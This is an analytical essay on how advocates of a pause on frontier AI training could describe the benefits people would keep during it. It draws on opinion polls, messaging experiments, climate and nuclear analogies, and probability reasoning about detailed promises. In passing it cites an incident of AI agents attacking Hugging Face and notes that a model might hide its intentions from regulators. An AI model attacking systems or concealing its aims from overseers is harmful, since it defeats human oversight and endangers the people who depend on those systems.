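Describing the benefits that would remain under a pause would matter most to people who expect a lot from AI and fear losing it. Many Americans expect fairly little from AI in medicine. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how capable AI is compared with professionals at various tasks, and how capable it will be in ten years. Each person rated 15 randomly selected abilities.

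| Ability | AI better now | AI better in ten years | AI worse now | AI worse in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% | 38% | 34% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% | 39% | 33% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% | 48% | 44% |

By the time of this survey, an early version of Microsoft's diagnostic system had far outscored physicians on hard written cases. Even so, more people expected AI to be worse than professionals at diagnosis in 2036 than expected it to be better. People who expected it to be worse would not feel that a pause took much away. They might also be surprised to learn what existing software does in breast screening, so a description could raise their opinion of both AI and a pause.

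People tend to answer more favorably when polls ask broader questions about AI. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) reports that a majority of 1,604 adult citizens polled from 29 May to 1 June 2026 agreed that AI would alleviate suffering. In a CBS News (2026) poll of American adults on 13–15 May, 71% thought AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI for scientific and medical advances. This figure measures opinion about what the companies intend, not about whether they will succeed. In the same poll, 78% thought these companies wanted to replace human workers.

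Advocates may find it harder to win people over with growth than with medicine. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2026) reported in April, 42% of voters thought AI mostly hurt the national economy and 27% thought it helped. On job creation, 56% thought it hurt and 21% thought it helped. Many people would presumably hear "factories will keep automating during the pause" as a threat.

People may more readily believe a promise about tools they already use. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 20% of Americans had used AI tools for medical advice. An advocate can tell them that a limit on training would not affect those tools, although the trials described earlier give little evidence that people who consult a chatbot on their own get better care.

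### Experiments with messages about AI

Engagious, a research firm, came closest to testing promises of future benefits. In July and August 2026 it ran dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial to show how they feel about each sentence as they hear it. The groups were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants did not believe many of the "miraculous claims" in a pro-AI script, including claims about health, longevity and the economy.

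This hurts both sides of the argument about a pause. A critic who says a pause would deprive people of an extra century of life may not alarm them, and an advocate who promises spectacular cures from specialised AI probably won't comfort them. Smaller promises might do better, but Engagious didn't report testing any. The firm was also looking for a message in favour of safety rules, and focus groups are too small to show how common a reaction is.

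Its other main finding was that people seemed more persuaded by an event that had already happened than by warnings. In the first round, the script cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In the second round, it instead told the story of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and participants who had thought such dangers far-fetched now took them seriously. Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the story may not explain the whole difference. Still, an advocate might reasonably begin with a past trial, such as the one in Sweden, before describing 2030.

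Other research on AI messaging has mostly compared messages about different dangers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

The word "concrete" in the title of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) refers to harms close to home, not to detail about the future.

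Two more studies looked at arguments about the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts one of four passages, including a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. It asked how likely they thought a catastrophe was and how high a priority preventing one should be. Neither study compared an argument for restricting AI with the same argument plus a description of what people would keep.

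The most useful experiment on benefits took place in May 2024 with about 3,000 American adults. Researchers showed 829 of them a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Another 877 read a similar article about AI's risks, and 1,330 read only a definition of AI. Everyone then answered questions on a seven-point scale.

| Change compared with the definition alone | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
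|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will have good effects | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |

An advocate who spends a page on what AI can do for patients might therefore make readers a little more favorable toward AI in general, including the frontier models the advocate wants to stop. But reading about the benefits did not make people think regulation mattered less. The bad news had two to three times the effect of the good news, which suggests that adding the benefits people would keep to a warning would produce only a small gain.

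The researchers removed people who spent less than thirty seconds on an article. They had no such check for those who read only the definition, so the groups may have differed in how attentive they were. The length of the text probably matters too. In an earlier experiment with one-sentence messages, support for developing AI was 58% with no message, 59% after a positive one and 55% after a negative one.

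It would not be difficult to properly test whether describing life under a pause changes people's minds. Researchers could give everyone the same argument about danger and the same proposed pause. One group would also read about the benefits of AI they would keep, and another would read a text of equal length unrelated to AI. Researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 64% to 69%. They should offer guardrails as an alternative, since support for a pause collapses when people have that option, and record what people do as well as what they say. In one experiment with 8,000 people on the effects of conversations with AI, researchers recorded whether participants signed a petition, gave money or did a clicking task to raise more.

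### Describing the society that climate action would create

Climate campaigners have a similar problem, because they too ask people to make sacrifices now to avoid a danger later. In 2012 the psychologist Paul Bain and his colleagues reported on Australians who doubted that people were changing the climate. Without first having to accept the danger, these doubters expressed stronger intentions to act when a text described climate action as leading to a more caring society, or to economic and technological progress, than when it described the risks of climate change.

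In eight later studies with 595 people, published in 2013, Bain's team asked participants to imagine society in 2050 after a change such as successful climate action or the legalisation of marijuana. Participants rated how that society would differ in areas such as crime, technology and people's character. Across all the topics, support for the change was consistently linked to expecting people to be warmer and more moral, but not to expecting better technology or any other difference they rated. If the same held for AI, an advocate might do better to describe a doctor with time to listen than a hospital with better software. But these were correlations, and people may imagine a nicer society because they already like the policy.

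A third study, in 2016, surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries. Those who expected climate action to bring scientific and economic progress, or a more caring community, were more willing to act on climate change. These expectations mattered about as much as believing that climate change is important.

In 2016, Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath reported experiments in which Americans read about the economic, health or community benefits of climate policy instead of its role in avoiding climate risks. The new arguments did little or nothing to increase support. People who expect a policy to improve society may well favour it, but reading a few paragraphs is apparently not enough to create that expectation.

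The largest experiment on climate messages also shows why belief, policy support and action need to be measured separately. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team reported on 59,440 people in 63 countries, who each did one of eleven short exercises or none. Making climate change seem closer to home raised belief in it the most, by 2.3 percentage points. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Gloomy information increased willingness to share a message on social media by 12.1 points. No exercise increased the effort people put into a dull task that paid for planting trees, and some reduced it.

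The letter is the closest match to imagining life under a pause. An effect of that size would still leave support for the ban in the June survey at about 24% when set against guardrails, though it could matter in a close vote. The exercises worked mainly on people who already accepted climate change, which suggests that a hopeful description is less likely to win over sceptics.

### Denying a problem because of its solution

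A description might also help if people tend to deny a problem when they dislike the usual remedy, as Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay proposed in 2014. They called this solution aversion. In one experiment, Americans read a scientific forecast of warming along with a possible response. Only 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast when the response was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was free-market technology. Democrats' answers hardly differed. Campbell and Kay also found that supporters of gun control played down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

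By analogy, someone who thinks a pause means the end of medical progress may find it easier to decide that AI isn't dangerous. Learning that much of that progress would continue could make them more willing to accept the danger, though they might still prefer guardrails to a pause.

The analogy has two weaknesses. The 33-point gap comes from a small group of Republicans, so the true gap could be much smaller. People may also dislike a pause for reasons unrelated to medicine. The conservatives in the dial tests distrusted bureaucracy, and grudgingly accepted specific measures but not the idea of "more regulation". Some of the men worried that China wouldn't restrain itself. Describing hospitals wouldn't address either complaint, though a short, exact list of what the law would forbid might address the first.

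Engagious also found in its first round that participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Solution aversion is irrelevant for such people because their support didn't depend on believing in the worst danger.

### Imagined events and concrete words

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Just before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than the other group did. Carroll found a similar effect when people imagined a good or bad season for a college football team.

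In 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter tested whether imagining a benefit changes what people do. They told some residents of Tempe, Arizona, about the advantages of cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying those advantages. When the cable company later offered the service, 47% of the people who had imagined it subscribed, compared with 20% of the rest. The difference is impressive, though the experiment was small. The result may not apply to support for a pause, because a household can get cable television by subscribing, while a voter would get a better hospital only if millions of others also supported the pause, and even that might not be enough.

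Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Cialdini and others asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, judged the disease more likely after imagining it. Those who read about vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, judged it less likely, apparently because they struggled to picture it. Patients can easily picture a doctor who looks at them instead of typing. They would find "improved target selection in phase 2" much harder to imagine, and trying to do so might make the benefit seem less likely.

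These experiments are old, mostly small, and mostly about things people had no strong opinions on. In a more recent test of concrete wording, Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke reported in 2010 that people judged trivia statements more likely to be true when they were written in concrete language than in abstract language with the same meaning.

In 2019 Emma Henderson, Frédéric Vallée-Tourangeau and Daniel Simons repeated the first experiment with many more people, following a plan they had registered in advance. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations among the 246 people who took part on paper and 0.11 among the 220 who took part online. Both effects were smaller than in the original study, and either could be due to chance.

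So advocates have little reason to expect concrete words alone to make readers believe a claim. The better reason to give a dated figure is still that people can check it later.

### Why a detailed story is less likely to be true

Every detail a writer adds is another thing that can turn out wrong. If a description has five independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all five are true is:

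0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

| Number of details | Each 80% likely | Each 90% likely | Each 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 86% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 60% |

Yet a more detailed story can seem more probable, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second scenario can't be more likely, because it includes the first, but the second group gave higher estimates. The invasion made the break easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

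Detail can also make a description of the paused world more convincing. "Hospitals will see more patients by 2030" sounds like a slogan, but it starts to sound like a plan when an advocate adds that a model will draft the letters, each doctor will save thirty minutes and the hospital will use the time for clinics. The detailed version is less likely to come true, because every step has to happen. Laying out the steps helps a sceptic assess the claim, but other readers may take them as evidence for it.

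The 33% assumes that the details are independent, which they seldom are. If a health ministry pays for the model, adoption and training both become more likely, and the five details may tend to be all true or all false. The chance that all are true could then be as high as 80%. If the details depend on the same limited money or staff, that chance could be far below 33%.

It also matters whether the details form a list or a chain. Five separate benefits, such as better mammograms and fewer pump failures, form a list. With the figures above, four of the five come true on average, and there is a 74% chance that at least four do. The discharge letters form a chain, because patients gain nothing from the model if doctors spend the saved time on other paperwork. Long scenarios such as *AI 2040* contain both lists and chains, so a reader shouldn't dismiss a whole scenario just because some detail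 will certainly be wrong.

When a claim depends on a chain of events, a writer can estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Suppose there is a 70% chance that half the hospitals adopt the model, a 60% chance that it then saves thirty minutes a day, and a 50% chance that the time then goes to clinics. The chance of all three is 21%. An advocate who printed that figure beside the claim would write a less stirring paragraph but would avoid presenting a hope as a forecast.

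Stating a probability as a count may also help readers. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate results from a health survey of men. When asked for percentages, 65% of people gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When asked how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% did. "In about 21 of 100 futures like this one, patients get the extra appointments" is clumsy, but readers are less likely to misjudge it than a percentage.

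Writers can also leave out details that only make a scene vivid, such as a grandmother's name or the sunny Tuesday when she gets her scan, and keep those a critic can check, such as a date, an amount or a named payer. If imagining an event makes it seem more likely, the vivid details may persuade people of more than the evidence supports. A writer who does use them should add a second scene in which the saved half-hour goes to paperwork and the grandmother waits as long as before.

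## Why the promised benefits are doubted, and what can answer the doubt

Readers can doubt a description of life under a pause even if they find no mistake in it. Some think existing models are too weak to provide the promised benefits, or that claims about AI's benefits were always just marketing. Others believe in the benefits but expect the law to be extended to useful AI, or never to be lifted. Some distrust whoever is making the promise. More detail about how AI is used in hospitals, for example, helps with the first two doubts but does almost nothing about the others.

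### "Existing models are too weak"

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks language models lack the physical understanding and spatial reasoning that general intelligence needs, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). If he is right, the best robots, and perhaps some of the best medicines, will require a new kind of model, and a pause would stop anyone from training a large one. Scher and colleagues' treaty would restrict development further by limiting developers of larger models to training methods on an approved list.

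History also supports the doubt. Amodei compares safety research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and a pause that year would have left people with nothing better than those models. By 2030, the models of 2027 may look just as limited to anyone who can imagine their successors.

The best reply is that a model can become much more useful after its training ends. Agents depend on a harness, the software that gives a model tools and files and then prompts it for each next step. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 became much more useful in late 2025 because of changes to its harness, not to the model itself. Thompson, who writes about the technology business, has since built his own harness with AI's help, though he found it very difficult. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told him that Microsoft runs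 models from several developers in a single harness. A hospital with such a harness could switch to another old model if the supplier of its current one closed.

But a harness can only draw out abilities the model already has. LeCun's doubt still applies to robots in unfamiliar places and to the hope that AI will choose better drug targets. It barely applies to breast-screening software, which doesn't need general intelligence.

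### "The benefits are mostly hype"

In June 2026 Anthropic published a report warning that AI might soon build its own successors. According to Fudan University, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, called it a "bait and switch" because most of its evidence concerned faster programming under human supervision. By September Amodei reported that AI's ability to build the next generation had drastically sped up progress, so Marcus's specific criticism has held up poorly. But the same complaint can be made about benefits when a company measures a real gain at one task and leaves the public to imagine a transformation.

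Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to its internal repositories in May 2026. That figure may alarm voters, but investors can also take it as a sign that the product works. The same is true of the medical studies by OpenAI and Microsoft.

An advocate can answer with evidence from people who had nothing to sell, especially the Swedish screening trial. An advocate can also point out that if AI's benefits are mostly hype, a pause gives up very little, so nobody can consistently call the benefits imaginary and complain that a pause would throw them away.

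That second reply may be sound but fail to persuade, since someone who thinks the benefits are hype often thinks the danger is hype too. Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, described the public argument as polarised between extinction and hype. He would love to see a global slowdown, but he told Tribe (2026), in *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, that people should be a bit sceptical of technology leaders who may be promoting fear for marketing or to keep out competitors. Small claims that outsiders have checked are the most likely to satisfy someone like him, but there are not many yet. Outside a few uses such as breast screening and colonoscopy, most of the evidence is still test scores or comes from sellers.

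### "The restriction will spread to useful AI"

Thompson himself objects to the reasoning behind a restriction. He argues that giving future people the same weight as those alive today favours safety so heavily that innovation becomes impossible and freedom intolerable. If he is right, even an exemption for cancer research would never be secure.

Falling computing prices add to the doubt. In 2023 one critic of long pauses pointed to an estimate that people might eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which then cost around $1 million. Scher and colleagues' treaty bans new training at that same level. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban raised the price elevenfold but hardware kept improving, the price would return to its earlier level after about three and a half halvings, or seven to ten years. Inspectors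 might then have to watch much smaller groups of chips, including those in hospitals.

Stinson (2026) argues in *If Whoever Wins AI Wins* that slowing AI in health care risks harming patients. They could be harmed even without a ban on medical AI if a hospital's lawyers refused to approve a permitted system because they couldn't tell whether it was legal.

The most encouraging precedent comes from genetics. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety rules based on each experiment's risk. The restriction stayed narrow and a new industry developed alongside it. By 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by modified bacteria.

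The comparison is limited because scientists ran that pause themselves, before much money was at stake. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* points out that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. Nuclear power in the United States is a less encouraging example. Building a plant is legal, but capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements.

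An advocate can reduce this doubt by asking for a law that names protected uses and makes the regulator justify any change. No wording can remove the doubt entirely, because later governments can amend the law, and cheaper computing would give them a reason to.

### "It will never be lifted"

The same critic of long pauses put the chance of a lasting restriction at between 10% and 50%, defining it as one with no fixed end date that delayed advanced AI by at least ten years. He saw precedents for both temporary and lasting restrictions. Governments soon lifted a 2014 halt to funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. But Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power, after the Fukushima accident in 2011, became part of a plan to close every plant.

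He expected an AI pause to go the German way. Regulators would probably want proof that a new model was safe, and nobody knows how to prove this for a model that might hide its intentions. Chips would keep improving and accumulating, so each year of the pause would make a sudden leap in AI more likely when it ended, and governments would grow more nervous about ending it. People who feared for their jobs would have their own reasons to keep the pause going.

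Some advocates strengthen his case. Elmore and De Simone, who lead the campaign group PauseAI US, say that solving alignment would not be enough to resume work on superintelligence. They list seven further conditions, including trustworthy guardrails, plans for mass unemployment, a broad consensus such as a global referendum, and a cultural shift towards thinking about future generations. If each of the eight conditions, counting alignment, had an 80% chance of being met within twenty years (an invented figure) and the chances were independent, the chance of meeting them all would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

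Their list applies to superintelligence, so a government could let companies train somewhat stronger models much earlier. It could also agree to a fixed term, as Finke recommends, after which the limit lapses unless countries renew it. A cap on chip production would reduce the jump in AI capability when the limit ends.

The critic's other main argument partly weakens this one. He thinks a pause lasting decades would need worldwide surveillance, because any country that broke it could grow enormously rich, much as tax havens profit by undercutting their neighbours. If a pause is that hard to maintain, it may well collapse before it becomes permanent.

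Nobody can guarantee that a legislature won't renew a temporary law, and if the pause were extended, cures that people expected to be delayed would be lost. Advocates who privately hope for a ban lasting decades should not call it a pause in public, because if even one of them admits to that hope, critics can use the admission to discredit everyone else who uses the word.

### "The speaker gains from it"

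On the night Amodei called for a slowdown, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

Commentators who suspected an ulterior motive disagreed about what it was. An article from The Conversation, reprinted in EconoTimes, suggests several ways the leading companies might benefit. A voluntary slowdown could delay stricter laws, such as Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. The companies could also recover some of what they had spent on existing models.

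In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) thinks the industry doesn't need to capture the rules because it is "the father of the regulations". In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) calls the executives' dark warnings misdirection. Writing from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) says Trump is a fool to think no regulation is needed, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

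Anthropic's timing made it easy to suspect its motives. According to Fudan University, the company filed confidentially for a share offering on June 1, 2026, a week after investors had valued it at $965 billion. On June 4 it called for leading laboratories to slow down or pause together, and on June 9 it released two new models. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that he isn't worried enough to delay going public. Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

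Alexander gives the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Several people have also given up money to warn the public, including Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September, probably losing millions of dollars in shares.

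This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere and that people outside the companies share it. But it doesn't show whether the benefits promised under a restriction would arrive. Even if thousands of researchers are right about the danger of extinction, clinics could still ignore the AI they already have.

Company heads who promise those benefits are also describing a product their company sells. If no one may release a better model, whoever owns the best existing one can keep selling it. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company pause alone, move its researchers to alignment and product work, and resume training if others don't follow. The product work would help patients get more out of an old model, but it would also help the company make more money from it.

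The profit motive explains support for a slowdown better than support for a real pause. In the investor's estimate described earlier, a two-year international pause would cut the value of the frontier laboratories by about two-thirds, so an executive seeking profit would not want one. Not everyone in the industry wants to slow down, either. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, has pushed back against the idea.

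The economist Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, thinks the heads of rival AI companies sincerely worry about safety but worry more about losing, since each believes the world would be best off if his own company won. He advises watching what they spend on computing power, which is the most useful test. In September the race to invest was intensifying, despite talk of a pause.

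Outside evaluation could provide another test, if the evaluators were independent. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because the government forces them to. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator earning a fifth of that would have a reason to please a future employer. An evaluator with a public salary and legal powers would be more convincing.

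Even campaigners who own no shares in AI companies benefit from a cheerful account of life under a pause, because it attracts supporters and donors. The campaigners may also believe it because they want to. The estimates behind any promised benefit should come from someone who neither sells AI nor campaigns against it.

### Electricity "too cheap to meter"

The best-known example of overselling a modern technology is nuclear power. Lewis Strauss chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry. On 16 September 1954, he told science writers in New York that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage, he predicted an end to famine and far longer lives as disease declined and scientists learned what causes ageing.

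People still argue about what Strauss meant. His son later said he had been thinking of fusion, which the government was then researching in secret. Thomas Wellock, a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, thinks Strauss probably meant ordinary reactors. When asked about the remark on a broadcast a few days later, Strauss compared the electricity to household water that was too cheap to meter. Households without a meter usually pay a flat charge, so he didn't mean the electricity would be free. Many people in the industry hoped only to match the price of coal.

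The prediction about nuclear power failed mainly because fuel is a small part of the cost. Building the plant is the expensive part, and American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their first estimates. Promises about AI could fail in the same way if AI makes drug molecules cheap to design but human trials stay as expensive as before.

It is much harder to show that the phrase damaged trust. Opponents have quoted it for decades, but that doesn't prove it changed anyone's mind. In the mid-1970s, twenty years after the speech, most Americans still told pollsters they favoured building more nuclear plants. Opposition grew after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Nobody measured how people's trust changed as the promise failed, so the effect of that failure can't be separated from the effects of accidents, secrecy and rising bills.

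The case does show how people remember a promise. They still repeat the phrase, but many have forgotten who said it, any doubt about what he meant, and his colleagues' caution, and now attribute it to the whole industry. Critics of an AI pause will likewise quote the boldest sentence in a description and leave out its qualifications, so advocates should make sure that sentence is true without them.

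### Stating the opposing case

Since the 1940s, psychologists have compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which also mention the opposing case. In 1991 the communication researcher Mike Allen combined the results of earlier experiments and found that two-sided messages persuaded more people than one-sided messages if they answered the objections, but fewer if they only mentioned the objections.

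Daniel O'Keefe reached a similar result in 1999 from 107 comparisons with about 20,000 participants. The correlation with persuasion was about +0.08 when a message answered the objections and about −0.05 when it did not. These effects are small. A correlation of 0.08 is roughly the difference between persuading 54 people out of 100 and 46.

By contrast, O'Keefe found that advertisements that admitted a flaw without answering it seemed more credible than one-sided ones but sold no better. The usual explanation is that people don't expect sellers to volunteer bad news, so they think a seller who does is honest. They may be less impressed by an admission the speaker had to make anyway. If newspapers have already reported that a pause would delay cancer drugs, an advocate probably gains little by conceding it.

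In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues ran experiments in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read different descriptions of a Covid vaccine. Descriptions that were open about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine.

In 2022 John Kerr and colleagues tested messages about nuclear power on people in Britain. Some read a persuasive text and others read a balanced one that included risks and uncertainties. Readers trusted the balanced text more, but those who read the persuasive text supported nuclear power more strongly afterwards. In the same research, which also covered vaccines, balanced texts gained the most trust among people who started out neutral or opposed.

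Mengran Xu and Richard Petty reported in 2022 that two-sided messages also worked relatively well on people whose opposing view rested on moral conviction. These people seemed more open to a speaker who had acknowledged their position. A reader who thinks it is wrong to make dying patients wait might respond the same way.

Nobody has run these experiments on an AI pause, but they suggest that admitting a drawback helps most when the audience is doubtful and the speaker volunteers the drawback and then responds to it. It helps least in front of supporters, who may not have thought of the objection, or when the speaker mentions a serious loss without responding to it.

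Advocates can answer the doubt by admitting the loss plainly. "Some cancer drugs will arrive later, and we think this is worth it because the danger is greater" is a complete reply, even though many readers will reject it. A one-sided message may work better for an advocate who wants to win a vote next week, but one who expects to defend the same pause for ten years will have more need of the trust that admitting the loss can earn.

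### One promise, rewritten

The promise that "AI will still cure cancer during a pause" is short and hopeful, but no one can check it. Each row of the table below adds one element to that promise. The example uses an invented country that screens 2 million women a year for breast cancer.

| Element added | New wording | Doubt it meets | Appeal it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of benefit | Software that already exists will help doctors find breast cancer during the pause. | Existing models are too weak: a large trial has tested this kind of software. | "Cure" becomes "help find", and one cancer replaces all of them. |
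| Path to patients | It will score each mammogram, and two radiologists will read the riskiest images. The law will protect its use. | The restriction will spread. | A miracle becomes office routine. |
| Date | Half of the screening centres will use it by the end of 2030. | The pause will never be lifted: this gain does not depend on its ending. | Women screened next month may get nothing. |
| Range | Those centres will find 500 to 1,400 more cancers a year. | The benefits are hype. | There is no single impressive number, and the low end is modest. |
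| Price | The software will cost $5 million a year, and some new cancer drugs will come later because of the pause. | The speaker gains from it: the audience learns who pays and who loses. | The benefit no longer sounds free. |
| Failing result | The promise fails if centres with the software find fewer than 0.5 extra cancers per thousand women. | Hype, and the speaker's interest. | The advocate can no longer declare success whatever happens. |

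The top of the range comes from the Swedish trial, where radiologists using the software found 1.4 more cancers per thousand women. Half the centres would screen a million women a year, so the same gain would mean finding 1,400 more cancers annually. The bottom of the range is based on the assumption that ordinary clinics achieve only about a third of that gain. The price is based on an invented fee of $5 per woman.

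If two radiologists read every image, those million women would require 2 million readings. The trial cut readings by 44%, which would mean 880,000 fewer here, so the software would pay for itself if a reading cost more than about $5.70. An honest estimate of the cost can sometimes restore a little of the lost appeal.

The test needs a fair comparison, because centres that adopt the software early may be better run. The health ministry could introduce it in a random order and compare centres that have it with those still waiting. It should also count cancers diagnosed between screenings, as the Swedish investigators did. The full promise then reads:

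> During the pause, radiologists will go on using existing software to help find breast cancer. By the end of 2030, half of our screening centres will have it, and they will find 500 to 1,400 more cancers a year, some of which would never have caused harm. The software will cost $5 million a year. The pause will also delay some new cancer drugs, and some patients will die waiting for them. We support the pause because we think the danger from stronger AI is greater. If centres with the software find fewer than 0.5 extra cancers per thousand women in 2031, or if more cancers appear between screenings, we were wrong about this benefit.

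Few people would put the longer version of the promise on a placard. "AI will go on helping doctors find breast cancer" fits on one, and it stays true when a critic quotes it alone. Advocates can then give the longer version to anyone who asks. It will still disappoint a patient whose cancer has spread, because earlier detection comes too late for that person. Rewording the promise would not fix this, so the advocate would have to offer something else, such as money for trials.

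### What could back a promise

Doubts about the law and the speaker concern what people will do later, so better evidence about AI can't settle them. An advocate can only support arrangements that would make the promise harder to break.

A national law could go further than Scher and colleagues' treaty in protecting access to existing models. It could require a company that withdraws a model to give hospitals two years' notice, or to leave a copy with a public body that would run it for them. This would also weaken the suspicion that the owner of the best old model will raise its price once nobody can compete with it, especially if the law limited the price. However, the extra copy could be stolen, and a government might discover that a protected model is dangerous. The law would need an exception for dangerous models, and people who expect the restriction to spread will worry about how officials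 use that exception.

A pause law could include a binding commitment of public money for cancer trials. Several governments and the Gates Foundation made a similar commitment in 2009, when they pledged $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, on terms fixed in advance, if companies supplied suitable ones. At an illustrative cost of $50 million per trial, $2 billion a year would pay for 40 phase 3 trials a year, of which 10 to 12 might succeed at the usual rate. The true gain would be smaller, because companies would have paid for some of those trials anyway. But patients whose cancer has spread could hope for new treatments before 2035 without a stronger AI model.

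The national statistics office, rather than the campaign or an AI company, could publish a few indicators every year. These might include the share of screening centres that use AI, the number of extra cancers found, the price of running an old model on a standard task, and the number of drugs entering trials. The office should choose them before the pause begins. Officials may neglect whatever the indicators leave out, and counting the cancers found could reward finding harmless ones. Publishing deaths and false alarms too would help.

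A law can tell officials to review a pause after five years, or it can say that the pause ends after five years unless the legislature votes to extend it. Only the second puts the burden on people who want the pause to continue. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban lapsed when Congress did not renew it. But Congress repeatedly extended temporary surveillance powers it had granted after the attacks of September 2001. An end date therefore makes a pause easier to lift but doesn't ensure that it will be lifted. A deadlocked legislature could also let the pause lapse just as the technology became most dangerous.

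Campaigners can't bind a government to protect these benefits, but they can publish the clauses they want and say they will oppose a pause that leaves them out. Keeping that promise could mean losing the law they have worked for, which makes it more believable than further description of how hospitals would benefit.
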